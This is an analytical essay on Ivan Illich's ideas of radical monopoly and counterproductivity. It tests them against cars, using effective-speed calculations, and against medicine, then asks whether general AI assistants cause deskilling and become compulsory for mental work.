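# Radical monopoly and counterproductivity: do general AI assistants erode the abilities they extend?

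## What radical monopoly and counterproductivity mean

Radical monopoly and counterproductivity are terms from the social critic Ivan Illich, who argued in the 1970s that tools and institutions that grow past a certain scale begin to disable the abilities people built them to extend. He had mostly schools, cars and hospitals in mind, but some writers now apply the argument to general AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Whether it fits them depends on what the terms mean, and Illich meant something narrower than a general complaint about dependence on technology.

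Illich used the word "tool" broadly, for anything people design to serve a purpose. Hammers, power stations, school curricula and marriage laws are all tools in this sense, and so is a computer program that answers questions.

### Radical monopoly

In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) defines a radical monopoly as the dominance of one type of product, whatever its brand, over a need that people could once meet by themselves. He contrasts this with an ordinary monopoly, such as Coca-Cola might hold over soft drinks in Nicaragua by being the only maker there that advertises with modern means. Nicaraguans can still drink water or beer. Cars hold a radical monopoly in Los Angeles because they have practically ruled out getting about on foot or by bicycle, whether people drive Chevrolets or Fords.

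Cars gain a radical monopoly by reshaping the places people travel through. Motorways take up land and cut through neighbourhoods, and destinations move further apart until only a car can cover the distances. Illich treats this as separate from fuel consumption and fatal crashes, which he also counts against cars. Clean, perfectly safe cars would still leave people unable to get around on foot, and so would fast public buses. More competition would not help either, since even twenty rival manufacturers can share a radical monopoly. Similarly, if office work became impossible without an AI assistant, competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might lower the price, but people still couldn't choose to work without one.

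The walker in Los Angeles faces what Illich calls compulsory consumption. This means having to use a product, whether or not a law requires it, because others have arranged the surroundings for those who use it. Illich thought, for example, that discrimination against the unschooled and teachers' control over the materials people need for learning did more to make school unavoidable than truancy laws did.

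Illich's account of burial in Mexico shows how a radical monopoly can arise. A generation before he wrote, families handled the wake, the funeral and the dinner themselves, and left only the grave and the blessing to professionals. When funeral homes opened in the big cities, they had trouble finding clients because people still knew how to bury their dead. During the 1960s the funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and began to sell packages that included the casket, church service and embalming. By the time Illich wrote, legislators were making the undertaker's services compulsory, and in his account families lost the choice while they still had the skill to do without them.

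Illich's later wording in *Medical Nemesis* (1976) is ambiguous. He wrote that ordinary monopolies corner the market, while radical monopolies "disable people from doing or making things on their own". "Disable" could mean that people no longer know how to do the thing, or that they know how but no longer have anywhere to do it. Illich had both in mind and did not always say which he meant. He also thought nobody could define an intolerable radical monopoly in advance, and left that decision to politics.

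### Convivial tools and the second watershed

Illich calls the opposite kind of tool "convivial". People can easily use such a tool for purposes they choose themselves, or leave it alone. They need no certificate to use it, and one person's use does not get in the way of another's. The telephone is convivial because anyone with a coin can call whomever they like, and no official can determine what they say. Illich describes the alphabet and the printing press as almost ideally convivial, and the library, at its best, as the prototype of a convivial tool.

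Whether a tool is convivial doesn't depend on how advanced it is. Illich counts as convivial both the telephone, which relies on sophisticated engineering, and a Mexican street market, which needs very little planning. An AI assistant that takes requests in plain language, for any purpose, seems to meet much of the definition, although *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) does not count AI agents that diminish human autonomy as convivial.

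The "leave alone" half of the definition is the harder one to meet, even for Illich's own examples. He writes that people can take or leave the alphabet as they wish, but this can hardly be true in a city full of forms and street signs, where an adult who cannot read is about as badly off as a pedestrian in Los Angeles. Either the alphabet is less convivial than he thought, or some tools are worth having even after they become hard to refuse.

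Illich thought that major institutions pass two turning points, which he called watersheds. At the first, new knowledge solves a clearly stated problem and measurement confirms the improvement. After the second, further growth of a tool does its own purpose more harm than good. He dated medicine's two watersheds to about 1913 and the mid-1950s. He thought motor transport had passed its second once vehicles had "created more distances than they helped to bridge".

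### Counterproductivity

Counterproductivity is Illich's later name for the condition beyond the second watershed. In the sixth chapter of *Medical Nemesis*, he wrote that it exists when the use of an institution "takes away from society those things the institution was designed to provide". He complained that people confuse it with two ideas from economics, declining marginal utility and negative externality.

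When a household that already has one car buys another, the second car is useful, but less so than the first. This is declining marginal utility. The neighbors who breathe the exhaust and hear the engine suffer a negative externality, a harm that isn't included in the car's price. Governments and insurers can add some externalities to the price, as compulsory insurance does with collision damage, but Illich doubted that this would work for most of them.

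Suppose so many people drive that the baker and the grocer move out to the ring road, and a ten-minute walk becomes a fifteen-minute drive. The household then has more transport but worse access to bread, which is an example of counterproductivity. No tax or insurance scheme can shift this harm elsewhere, because the harm is a failure to provide the access that transport is for.

Illich wrote no equation for this, but his reasoning has a simple form. Let I be what industry contributes to some purpose, A what people contribute by their own efforts, and T the total:

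T = I + A

All three depend on how far the industry has grown. Under declining marginal utility, each step of growth adds less to I than the one before. Counterproductivity begins when a step takes more away from A than it adds to I, so that T falls. Growth need not reduce A. *Medical Nemesis* lists bicycles, printing presses and X-ray equipment among the industrial products that can make people's own activity more effective. Official statistics tend to record only I, measured in passenger-miles or diplomas, and this can keep rising long after T has begun to fall.

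The weakness is that Illich gave no way to measure T, which has to stand for people getting where they need to go or knowing what they need to know. He thought only political judgement could strike the balance.

Illich also built an explanation into the term. He held that the basic cause of counterproductivity is the paralysis of what people do for themselves, not technical mistakes or class exploitation. This is an empirical claim that could be false in a given case. If an AI assistant made a firm's reports worse by inserting errors, the assistant would be a faulty product. Illich's diagnosis would apply only if the reports got worse because the staff had stopped thinking them through.

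### What there is to measure

A general AI assistant does many kinds of mental work on request. By late 2026 the leading ones draft text, explain, translate, do mathematics and write software, and they can work as agents that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. Each of Illich's examples served roughly one need, but an assistant serves dozens, so a claim that AI has become a radical monopoly has to name the need, such as writing a letter or passing a course. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that coursework makes up about one in eight conversations on one major platform, and that the most common way to use that platform is to hand over a task and take back the output.

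Psychologists call this kind of handing-over cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work a task requires. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) regard offloading as often a sensible adaptation, but see a danger in offloading the practice that builds a skill. A student who lets an assistant find every bug in a program gives up the main way of learning to find bugs, whereas an accountant who lets a spreadsheet add up the columns gives up only a task.

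Three different things share one name, which makes it hard to discuss whether any of this does harm. Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the tool, and unaided ability is how well the same person does it without the tool. The third is the set of conditions facing someone who does not use the tool, such as whether deadlines, prices and application procedures still accommodate them.

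Fan supplies notation for the first two. Y is the immediate output, and K₀ and K₁ are a person's unaided capability before and after a period of use. The change in capability is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. To measure K, a tester has to take the tool away, and should also test after a delay and on unfamiliar problems, since people can do well on the day and retain little. Usage records from general-purpose assistants cover Y for millions of conversations but not K, so a rise in output could accompany either a gain or a loss in ability.

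An experiment with logic puzzles shows roughly how misleading Y can be. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask an AI for help, and varied the penalty for asking. People asked more often when the penalty was lower. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions from their assisted scores overestimated what they could do alone. Participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may have asked more often. The researchers used a statistical model to separate initial ability from later change, which is less reliable than assigning help at random. This limitation hardly affects the narrower finding that assisted scores are a poor guide to unaided ones.

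Fan's scheme leaves out the third quantity. Riva and colleagues also omit it from their proposal to assess the individual, the organisation and the human–AI system separately. Both schemes cover people who use AI, whereas radical monopoly concerns people who would rather not use it. Suppose a translator keeps all her skill, but the agencies she works for now set rates and deadlines on the assumption that software produces the first draft. Her K has not changed and no test of her ability would show a problem, but she can no longer earn a living the way she used to.

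People may have low unaided ability because they lost a skill they once had, which is deskilling, or because they never acquired it, which medical writers call never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) separates the two and adds mis-skilling, in which a clinician absorbs the tool's errors. *AI In Dental Education* (Quinn, 2026) argues that never-skilling is the main worry for dental students because they have no established expertise to lose. Both deskilling and never-skilling can apply to the same person, since an experienced programmer is still a beginner with an unfamiliar software library.

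Deskilling and never-skilling require different tests. Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing people's scores with their own earlier ones. People who never learned a skill have no earlier score, so researchers have to compare them with others who learned it without the tool. Never-skilling also means that a society can lose a skill even though no individual does. The Mexican families who knew how to hold a wake could have kept that knowledge all their lives while their grandchildren never learned it.

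### Why one does not imply the other

A product can be a radical monopoly without being counterproductive, although Illich thought the two went together, and in the case of cars perhaps they do. Piped water in a large city fits the definition of a radical monopoly fairly closely, because hardly anyone there could dig a well or would want to drink from the river. But it still does its job, and Illich himself credits germ-free water with reducing infant deaths from diarrhoea.

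Counterproductivity can also occur without radical monopoly. Students might use a revision aid that no school requires and no employer asks about, simply because it makes homework easier, and most of them might learn less than they would have from the textbook. A student who ignored the aid would be at no disadvantage and might well do better. A follower of Illich could object that this example separates two things he linked, since he traced counterproductivity to the destruction of the conditions in which people do things for themselves. But he included psychological conditions as well as environmental and social ones, and these students have lost one of the psychological conditions, the habit of struggling with the textbook, even though they still have the book.

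Claims about AI assistants therefore need two kinds of evidence. A trial in which learners do worse after losing the assistant provides only partial evidence about counterproductivity, because Illich's term concerns effects on a whole society and the trial measures one class. A count of job advertisements that require experience with AI provides evidence about radical monopoly. It does not establish counterproductivity, because an employer could require a tool that makes its staff better at their work, both with the tool and without it.

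## Illich's argument for thresholds, tested on cars and medicine

Illich gave his most precise account of a threshold in *Energy and Equity* (1973), an essay on traffic that first appeared in *Le Monde*. He argued that transport begins to take up more of a society's time than it saves once any vehicle in regular use goes faster than about 15 miles per hour. Traffic is the fairest place to test the theory because speeds, distances and hours are much easier to measure than learning or health.

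### From speed to lost time

The essay divides traffic into transit, which is movement by muscle, on foot or by bicycle, and transport, which is movement by motor. Healthy people are roughly equal at transit, and they can walk at three to four miles per hour in any direction they like. Transport is an industrial product that they have to buy.

Faster vehicles make it practical to put things further apart. In one of Illich's examples, ambulances allow clinics to move too far away for anyone to carry a sick child there. In another, a village high in the Andes loses part of its local market once heavy lorries can reach it. Even people who used to manage without a vehicle then need one to get to the clinic or the market. The journey takes time and money, and most of them can get the money only by working longer. Fast vehicles also take road space from slow ones. In Bombay, he wrote, the cars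 of a very few owners disrupted the flow of thousands of bicycles and pedicabs. Past a critical speed, people lose more hours in these ways than the fast travellers save.

His evidence for putting the critical speed at 15 mph was thin. He wrote that "from our limited information" shortage of time seemed to grow everywhere after some vehicle broke that barrier, and he admitted that there was little research on this. Elsewhere in the essay he put the threshold at four or six times walking speed, which could mean anything from 12 to 24 mph, and he described a well-developed transport system with a top speed of 25. It is probably best to read his figure as roughly the speed of a bicycle. Below that speed he favoured motors, which could carry the sick and the lame and help people up hills.

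In the best-known part of the essay, Illich calculates a car's average speed from all the time its owner devotes to it. His typical American man devotes more than 1,600 hours a year to his car, counting time spent driving and parking it and working to pay for the car, petrol, tolls, insurance and fines. He travels 7,500 miles in that year, or less than five miles for each hour. Illich added that traffic takes up 28 per cent of the time budget in such a society, compared with 3 to 8 per cent in countries without a transport industry.

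The comparison is less damning than it looks. If the percentages refer to waking hours, as the American one seems to, then 3 to 8 per cent is about 175 to 470 hours a year, enough to walk between 500 and 1,900 miles. The driver goes at least four times as far. Illich's answer was that the walkers get everywhere they want to go, and that the driver's extra miles mostly cover distances that cars created. That may be true, but the calculation can't show it, because it counts every mile as equally useful. The calculation also gives only an average speed. A threshold requires that driving faster would make things worse, and that doesn't follow even if driving works out as slow as walking.

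### Effective speed

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French engineer and philosopher who was a friend of Illich's, did the arithmetic more carefully using French data for 1967. He divided the yearly cost of a vehicle by its owner's hourly income to find the working time it required. He added the time spent travelling, maintaining the vehicle, buying petrol and so on, and divided the yearly distance by the total. The result is the effective speed. The transport economist Frédéric Héran, in *About the effective speed of transport modes*, reprints Dupuy's results, in kilometres per hour:

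| Vehicle | Executive in Paris | Employee in a medium-sized town | Skilled worker in a medium-sized town | Farm worker in the countryside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 14 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Cheap car (Citroën 2CV) | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Mid-range car (Simca 1301) | 14 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Luxury car (Citroën DS21) | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

No car beats the bicycle for anyone, and cars do worst for the people who earn least. A farm worker with a luxury car would travel at walking pace, though probably few farm workers owned one.

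Héran turned the method into a formula. Let s be the average speed from door to door, k the cost per kilometre for each person carried, and w the hourly wage. A journey of d kilometres takes d/s hours to make and dk/w hours of work to pay for. Dividing d by the sum of the two gives the effective speed, E:

E = 1 / (1/s + k/w)

The distance cancels out, so E depends only on speed, cost per kilometre and wage. Héran's figures for France in 2012 are s = 40 km/h, k = €0.25 and w = €13. Each kilometre takes a minute and a half to drive and a little over a minute of work to pay for, so E is about 22.6 km/h. Even with an infinitely fast car, the driver would have to work to pay for each kilometre, so E can never exceed w/k, which is 52 km/h. A cyclist who averages 15 km/h at a cost of €0.13 per kilometre has an effective speed of 13 km/h.

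On these figures the average driver is well ahead, and may have been slightly ahead even when Illich was writing. In *Automobile versus bicyclette*, Héran (2014) points out that Jean-Pierre Dupuy took his cost figures from a motoring magazine that assumed people bought their cars new. Household spending data give a cost per person about a third lower. Héran estimates that French drivers' effective speed rose by 57 per cent between 1967 and 2012, from 14.4 to 22.6 km/h, while cyclists' rose by only 7 per cent.

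Rising pay explains most of the drivers' gain. Real hourly wages rose by about 150 per cent over the period, while average speed and cost per kilometre each rose by about 30 per cent. If cars had gone no faster in 2012 than in 1967, the formula would still give 19.3 km/h. So whether a car beats a bicycle depends heavily on how much the driver earns.

Effective speed also depends on where people drive. Héran finds that drivers have a higher effective speed than cyclists in the suburbs and the countryside, but a lower one in cities. In *Économie de la vitesse*, Crozet (2017) gives the example of someone on the minimum wage who drives through Paris at 20 km/h. Their effective speed is 13.3 km/h, about the same as a cyclist's. On a trip between cities at 50 km/h, with a second person in the car, the effective speed is about 30 km/h.

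Jean-Pierre Dupuy himself saw two problems with the method. It assumes that people can exchange working time for travelling time, but in the short run someone who sells the car and cycles to the office usually can't work shorter hours. It also treats an hour of work as no better than an hour in traffic, although work brings people into contact with others and lets them contribute something. Both objections are fair, but Héran notes that they apply equally to transport planners' standard calculations for forecasting traffic, which put a price on travel time in much the same way.

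### Why the sum gives no threshold

If cost and wage stay the same, E always rises with s. An increase of 1 km/h in speed raises effective speed by (E/s)² km/h, which is about 0.3 at Héran's figures and about 0.1 for a driver averaging 100 km/h. The gain shrinks as speed rises but never becomes a loss. This is declining marginal utility, one of the two ideas that Illich complained people confused with counterproductivity. His most famous calculation therefore supports a claim of declining marginal utility, which is weaker than the claim of counterproductivity.

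Effective speed can fall if the cost per kilometre rises steeply with speed. Crozet's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In 2001 a return flight between Paris and New York cost nearly €12,000, or about €1 per kilometre. A worker on the French minimum wage would have had to work 2,000 hours to pay for it, which gives an effective speed of about 6 km/h, compared with 104 km/h on an ordinary airliner. But travellers could see the price and buy the cheaper ticket, and Concorde's commercial flights ended in 2003. A product is unlikely to become compulsory when each buyer can easily see that it is a bad bargain.

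Héran gets a threshold by adding the costs that drivers impose on other people, such as noise, accidents and roads that pedestrians can't safely cross. He suggests that the full cost per kilometre might take the form a/s + bs + cs², where a, b and c are numbers that researchers would have to find. Putting this in place of k gives an effective speed that rises to a peak and then falls, with the peak at the speed where

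bs² + 2cs³ = w + a

In *Automobile versus bicyclette*, Héran puts the best speed in towns at around 30 km/h (about 19 mph), close to Illich's figure. But he gives no values for a, b and c, and says that working out the optimum for a town is practically impossible, so the 30 km/h is a judgement. The equation implies that the best speed rises with wages, unless people mind noise and danger more as they get richer. Noise and crashes are also externalities, whereas Illich's complaint was that speed pushes destinations apart.

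The basic formula doesn't capture that effect, because distance cancels out. But if there is a threshold of the kind Illich had in mind, it has to come from that effect.

Suppose a household's workplace, school and shops had moved 57 per cent further away between 1967 and 2012. The average driver's effective speed also rose by 57 per cent, so a driver would spend as much time as before reaching them, including the time spent working to pay for the travel. A cyclist would spend 47 per cent more. If the destinations had moved any further, drivers would have lost time too. A 1 per cent increase in speed raises effective speed by E/s per cent, which is 0.57 per cent at the 2012 figures. Drivers lose time overall if that increase pushes destinations apart by a larger percentage. Since E/s falls as speed increases, the same rate of spreading can be harmless to drivers at low speeds but make them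 lose time at high speeds. There would then be a real threshold, but it would depend on wages, prices and land use, and there is no reason to expect it to be 15 mph everywhere.

People have used speed to go further. According to Crozet, the average American travelled about 4 km a day in 1880 and nearly 80 km by the end of the twentieth century. Daily travel time hardly changed in the long run, and Héran puts it at about an hour. This counts against the idea that fast transport saves time. It also counts against Illich's prediction that people would spend more and more time on the road, although the figure leaves out the time they spend working to pay for travel.

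It doesn't show whether people wanted to travel further or had to. Many transport economists think they wanted to, because speed gives them a wider choice of jobs, shops and friends. Héran is sceptical. He argues that people make about as many trips as they used to, and that a distant destination is no more useful than a near one if they do the same thing there. He adds that people on the edge of a city can reach only a half to a third as many destinations in a given time as people in the centre, even though they travel much faster. This is good evidence that speed is a poor measure of access, but weaker evidence that speed reduced access, because it compares different places rather than the same place before and after cars arrived.

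### How each driver makes driving harder to avoid

Gabriel Dupuy (not Jean-Pierre Dupuy) suggests in *From the “magic circle” to “automobile dependence”* (1999) how surroundings could come to favour cars without anyone planning it. In the 1960s, American road engineers and the oil industry noticed that more traffic led to more roads, which led to more driving and more cars. Gabriel Dupuy compares this to a telephone system, which becomes more useful to join as more people join it. Economists call this a network effect. He divides the effect into three parts, one for each stage of becoming a driver, and uses the name "network effect" only for the last.

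The first stage is getting a licence. As licence holders become a larger share of the population, they gain more influence over the rules of the road, and Gabriel Dupuy calls the resulting advantage the club effect. In France at the time, people without a licence could drive only small cars with a top speed of 45 km/h, while licence holders could drive at 90 km/h on ordinary roads and 130 km/h on motorways. The second stage is buying a car. Garages and dealers multiply with the number of cars on the road, which is the fleet effect. Renault had nearly 7,000 dealers and agents in France, while Toyota had 250. The third stage is using the roads. Heavier traffic brings in more fuel tax, and the government spends the money on making busy roads faster. Dupuy acknowledges congestion but thinks this network effect outweighs it.

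He measures all three by accessibility, which depends on how densely services are spread and on the square of the speed at which people can travel. A 1 per cent increase in licence holders, cars or traffic raises a driver's accessibility by 0.5, 1 and 0.8 per cent respectively. In French surveys, a 1 per cent increase in cars went with an increase of about 0.8 per cent in licences and 0.6 per cent in traffic. The combined effect of 1 per cent more cars is therefore

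(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.8) + 1 ≈ 1.9 per cent

The direction of these effects is plausible, but the size is doubtful. The fleet effect makes up more than half of the total and comes from comparing different makes of car. It covers only services for cars, such as dealers, because he lacked the data to include shops and hospitals, and lacking access to those is a rather different problem. He also suggests that access could influence car use nine times as strongly as the price of fuel does, but this assumes that demand rises in step with access. On his more cautious assumption, access matters about as much as the cost of driving.

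Gabriel Dupuy sees dependence as a burden that this process places on people outside the system, such as the old, the young, the poor and many people in the countryside. He cites an American study in which commuters who relied on public transport took 75 per cent longer on average to get to work than those who drove. This comes closer to measuring a radical monopoly than anything in Illich, since it compares how people fare with and without the product. But the process has no threshold, because each new driver makes the system slightly more attractive to join and slightly harder to stay out of.

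One of Illich's examples also doesn't depend on a threshold of speed or power. He wrote in *Energy and Equity* that schools, employers and public offices in some South American countries had begun to turn away people with bare feet. Shoes use no fuel, and those people could walk as well as ever, but shoes became compulsory because institutions changed their rules.

Gabriel Dupuy doubts that taxes alone can reduce dependence on cars, partly because no single operator sets the price of joining the system. He would weaken the three effects directly. He would give people without a full licence a wider choice of small, slow vehicles and better provision for using them, and he would use car-sharing to reduce the number of cars people need to own. He would also build more roads, but slower ones. Motorways concentrate traffic on a few fast routes, which then attract more investment and become faster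 still. A dense network of slower roads follows the routes people want to take more closely, so drivers can give up some speed without losing much access.

Some European towns have tried slowing cars down. According to Héran, arguments like Illich's contributed directly to the first Dutch traffic-calming schemes in the 1970s, and German cities followed in the 1980s with zones limited to 30 km/h. In Berlin the share of trips made by bicycle rose from 2 per cent in 1974 to 13 per cent in 2008. Héran links this rise to the zones, but Berlin was also reunified in those years, and he doesn't compare it with similar cities that left their speed limits alone. The figures are still some evidence that a city that has come to depend on cars can become less dependent on them. Héran concludes that effective speed fails as a criticism of fast driving but that Illich was right about radical monopoly, and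 for cars both conclusions seem correct.

### Medicine since the 1950s

Illich dated medicine's second watershed to the mid-1950s. From then on, he wrote in *Tools for Conviviality*, the growing medical monopoly meant "more suffering for larger numbers of people". He gave no equivalent of the 15 mph limit for medicine.

Life expectancy in the United States rose from just under 70 years in 1955 to about 79 in 2019, and across the world from about 47 in the early 1950s to about 73. These figures are hard to reconcile with a general decline in health, at least if health means survival. But they don't show that medicine caused the increase. Illich attributed most of the earlier fall in deaths to sanitation, farming and other changes outside medicine, and he could have said something similar about the later one.

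Illich also had other defences. He wrote that his argument didn't strictly depend on the years 1913 and 1955, and that society has no way to add up the loneliness, illusion and prolonged suffering that medical treatment causes. Some of the extra years of life might be the kind he objected to, in which machines and drugs keep sick people alive. If so, no statistic about medicine as a whole could count against him, and his claim that medicine passed a second watershed around 1955 becomes a moral judgement.

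Some of Illich's claims about particular treatments were bad. Rhodri Evans, a general practitioner in Wales, reread the book for its fiftieth anniversary. In *Ivan Illich's Medical Nemesis at 50* (2024), he calls some of its criticisms of treatment "frankly dangerous". Illich had written that there was little evidence of effective treatment for most cancers other than skin cancer, that treatment for heart disease worked only in exceptional circumstances, and that drugs for high blood pressure put most patients who took them at risk of serious harm. Evans, who has spent his career with patients whose pain would not go away, also objects to the idea that modern medicine has robbed pain of its meaning.

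Vicente Navarro of Johns Hopkins University objected in *The Industrialization of Fetishism or the Fetishism of Industrialization* (1975) that Illich judged medicine by whether it cured people, when most illness in rich countries was chronic. Someone with severe arthritis may never recover and may live no longer for seeing a doctor, but can still be in less pain and more able to get about. Leaving out these benefits is a serious gap in Illich's account, and life expectancy figures don't measure them either. Navarro made this objection even though he was not especially impressed by the treatments of the day and thought Illich too optimistic about a few of them.

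Navarro's larger objection was that Illich blamed industrial growth and the power of the medical profession rather than capitalism. In Navarro's view, people who have no control over their work look for satisfaction in what they buy, including medical care, and doctors merely administer a dependence that the economy needs. He noted that the British government introduced national health insurance in 1911 over the profession's opposition, which suggests that doctors were not in charge. American medicine has since moved in the direction he described. Dunea (2021), himself a doctor, writes that American physicians are now mostly employees with little say, while corporations, insurers, manufacturers and regulators make up the establishment.

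If Navarro is right, taking powers away from doctors would do little to reduce people's dependence on medicine. This weakens Illich's explanation and remedy more than it weakens the concept of radical monopoly, which does not depend on who owns the product. A patient who can't manage without the system is in much the same position whether a doctor or an insurance company runs it.

Other doctors think Illich has aged well. In *The most devastating critique of medicine since Medical Nemesis by Ivan Illich*, the former *BMJ* editor Richard Smith (2019) reviews a book in which Seamus O'Mahony, an Irish gastroenterologist, argues that many of Illich's warnings have come true, among them runaway costs, declining value and the medicalisation of life and death. Rising costs and declining value are again a case of diminishing returns. They are a good reason to spend money elsewhere, but medicine could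 become very poor value long before it made a population less healthy.

The harm that medical care causes, which doctors call iatrogenesis, is closer to what Illich meant. Evans says that doctors now widely accept Illich's arguments about iatrogenesis, and that few would hesitate to take patients off drugs they don't need. He also credits Illich with foresight about antibiotics, which kill harmless bacteria and leave room for resistant ones. With antibiotics, unlike with effective speed, a course can be the right choice for the patient who takes it, while heavy use by everyone makes the drugs less effective for all. But resistance does not fit Illich's explanation of counterproductivity, that institutions paralyse what people do for themselves. It makes the industrial product itself work less well, even if nobody loses the ability to look after a sick child.

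Medicine also does not always weaken what people do for themselves. Illich himself counted insulin, which people with diabetes can inject at home, among the achievements of medicine before its second watershed. Evans reports that doctors increasingly see self-care as crucial in managing long-term conditions. It seems more accurate to say that particular drugs and practices defeat their own purpose than that medicine as a whole began to do so in 1955.

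Radical monopoly holds up better in medicine too, and again it needs no threshold. Illich complained that people had lost the right to declare themselves sick, because society accepted the claim only after a medical official had certified it. Someone with flu may know how to look after herself, and her doctor may be excellent, but if her employer won't give her paid sick leave without a certificate, she still has to get one.

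## The case that general AI assistants fit the pattern

Cars became hard to avoid once shops and workplaces had moved to suit drivers. Some critics of general AI assistants think something similar is beginning to happen to mental work. They argue that people practise a task less when an assistant can do it better than most of them could, or at least with less effort, and that employers, schools and websites start to expect the quantity and polish that assistants make possible. Anyone who works without an assistant then falls behind, so using one becomes compulsory in Illich's sense.

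Suppose the director of a small charity writes its grant applications herself. Other charities start using AI assistants, and the foundation they all apply to receives three times as many applications. The foundation responds by requiring more supporting documents at shorter notice. The director writes as well as ever, but she can't produce forty pages in a week, so she starts using an assistant too. Ten years later, nobody at the charity can write an application without an AI assistant.

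In this example, as with burial in Mexico, the compulsion comes first and the loss of skill follows, but the order could also be reversed. Few critics defend the whole argument. Those who start from Illich tend to concentrate on lost practice and say less about how an assistant would become compulsory.

### How people lose practice

In *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI*, engineering professor Josh Brake predicts that AI assistants will cause both never-skilling and deskilling. He first gives the best case for the other side. Illich wanted tools that let people realise their own vision, and an assistant seems to do that when someone who can't code describes a program and gets one that works. Brake replies that people gain expertise by struggling to make the thing themselves. With an assistant, they can go on producing without getting any better, and the skills they already have will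 slowly waste away.

This argument is persuasive for students and trainees, but less so for a shopkeeper who asks for a program to track stock, because he would probably never have learned to code. An assistant reduces how much someone practises a skill only if they would otherwise have practised it.

Even then, not all practice is worth having. Jeffrey Bilbro, in *What Problem Does ChatGPT Solve?* (2023), separates frustrating struggle, such as losing a draft to a computer fault, from productive struggle, such as working through a difficult book. He admits that the line is blurry, since practising scales is tedious but musicians need it. People also have to decide whether to skip the effort before they know what it would have taught them. Bilbro expects those who already think well to find good uses for assistants, and students to be most tempted to avoid thinking. If so, the adults who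 decide how schools use AI may be poor judges of the harm, because they learned to write without AI.

The philosopher Albert Borgmann had a more general account of what people give up when a machine takes over a task. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), he compared a wood-burning stove with central heating. The stove gave a family warmth, a place to gather and a share of the work. The mother lit the fire, the children kept the firebox filled and the father cut the wood. Central heating supplies only the warmth and keeps the machinery out of sight. Borgmann called such a system a device and what it supplies a commodity. An assistant that writes an essay on request fits the description well, because the student gets the essay without the reading, the false starts and the rewriting.

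Borgmann's distinction helps explain why the loss is easy to miss. People judge a device by the commodity it supplies, which may well be better than what they could make themselves. But most people with central heating don't want to go back to chopping wood, and Borgmann didn't ask them to. He wanted people to protect certain activities, such as cooking a meal for the family, and let devices do much of the rest. His argument gives no reason to protect grant writing, unless it teaches people something they need elsewhere. Unlike a boiler, an assistant can also explain how to do the work it takes over, if a user asks.

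Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher who died in 2020, called the loss of knowledge to machines "proletarianisation". Marx had described craftsmen whose skill passed into factory machinery, leaving them to tend it, and Stiegler extended the idea to people outside the factory. The gramophone and the radio, for example, let people hear music at home without needing someone who could play. He thought people could lose practical know-how, then the knowledge of how to live, and finally the ability to think for themselves. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, he wrote that the web had brought "a new stage of proletarianization". *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) places AI at the last stage, the loss of the capacity to think, and attributes to Stiegler the view that this loss is the hardest to reverse.

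Stiegler, however, regarded technologies as both poison and remedy. Writing also moved knowledge out of people's heads. According to *Automation and Loss of Knowledge*, he thought that some loss was unavoidable, and that it became a pure loss only if people failed to put the time and energy they saved into new kinds of knowledge. This is a more useful test than asking whether a skill has declined. For a translator who uses software for routine contracts, the result depends more on her agency than on the software. She passes the test if she spends the afternoon learning patent law, but not if the agency simply sends her twice as many contracts.

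Other writers make stronger claims about practice on less evidence. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) classes language models as deskilling when they replace essay writing, image generators when they replace artists, and chatbots when they replace human company. This classification doesn't measure how much skill people have lost. Cunha (2025), in *A perishable ability?*, considers whether people could largely lose the ability to write. His precedent is the Greek Dark Ages, from about 1200 to 800 BCE, when the Greeks lost writing altogether. But palace scribes had used the earlier script, Linear B, mainly to keep accounts, and it disappeared when the palaces that needed it fell. No machine took over the writing, so the episode is a better precedent for what could happen if employers stopped needing people who can write.

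### How institutions could make assistants compulsory

L. M. Sacasas, whose newsletter *The Convivial Society* is named after Illich's book, thinks that institutions created the conditions for AI to replace people long before it arrived. In *Render unto the machine*, he observes that AI replaces people most easily in work that organisations had already made mechanical, such as box-ticking and formulaic writing. He takes from Illich the idea that schools, hospitals and other institutions mainly taught people that they were inadequate without professional services. People who believe this may welcome a machine that takes over.

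In *The role of the University is to resist AI*, a talk on *Tools for Conviviality*, Dan McQuillan makes a similar argument about universities. He says students now hand their thinking to machines so easily because of fifty years of standardising and measuring education. If Sacasas and McQuillan are right, removing the assistants would not restore much. Their argument also makes AI less to blame, because someone who stops writing meaningless reports probably loses very little skill.

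*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes a mechanism that applies to more valuable work. Employers take on what it calls capability debt when they maintain visible output by weakening the skill, review and apprenticeship that reliable work depends on. A law firm might give AI the routine drafting that its trainees used to do. The contracts still go out on time and the wage bill falls, but ten years later the firm has fewer lawyers who can spot a bad clause. It can hire them from elsewhere only if other firms have kept training people. The paper also objects to some companies presenting AI as a cure for labour shortages while others use it to cut staff. In March 2026 Siemens told a US Senate subcommittee that industrial AI could help with more than 400,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs. The paper accepts that such shortages can be real, but a company that meets them with AI alone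 does nothing to train the workers it says it can't find.

Capability debt explains why a firm might become dependent on AI, but not why an individual would have to use it. *Normativity and Productivism* (2026) comes closer to explaining this. It applies both of Illich's terms to AI tools that translate sign language for deaf people, and predicts that these tools are very likely to gain a radical monopoly. Suppose a hospital installs such a tool and stops booking interpreters. A deaf patient who prefers an interpreter no longer has one, although she signs as well as before. Hearing staff also have less reason to learn to sign. A tool meant to include deaf people could then leave them more isolated, which would be counterproductivity in Illich's sense. This is a prediction, and it concerns a specialised tool rather than a general assistant.

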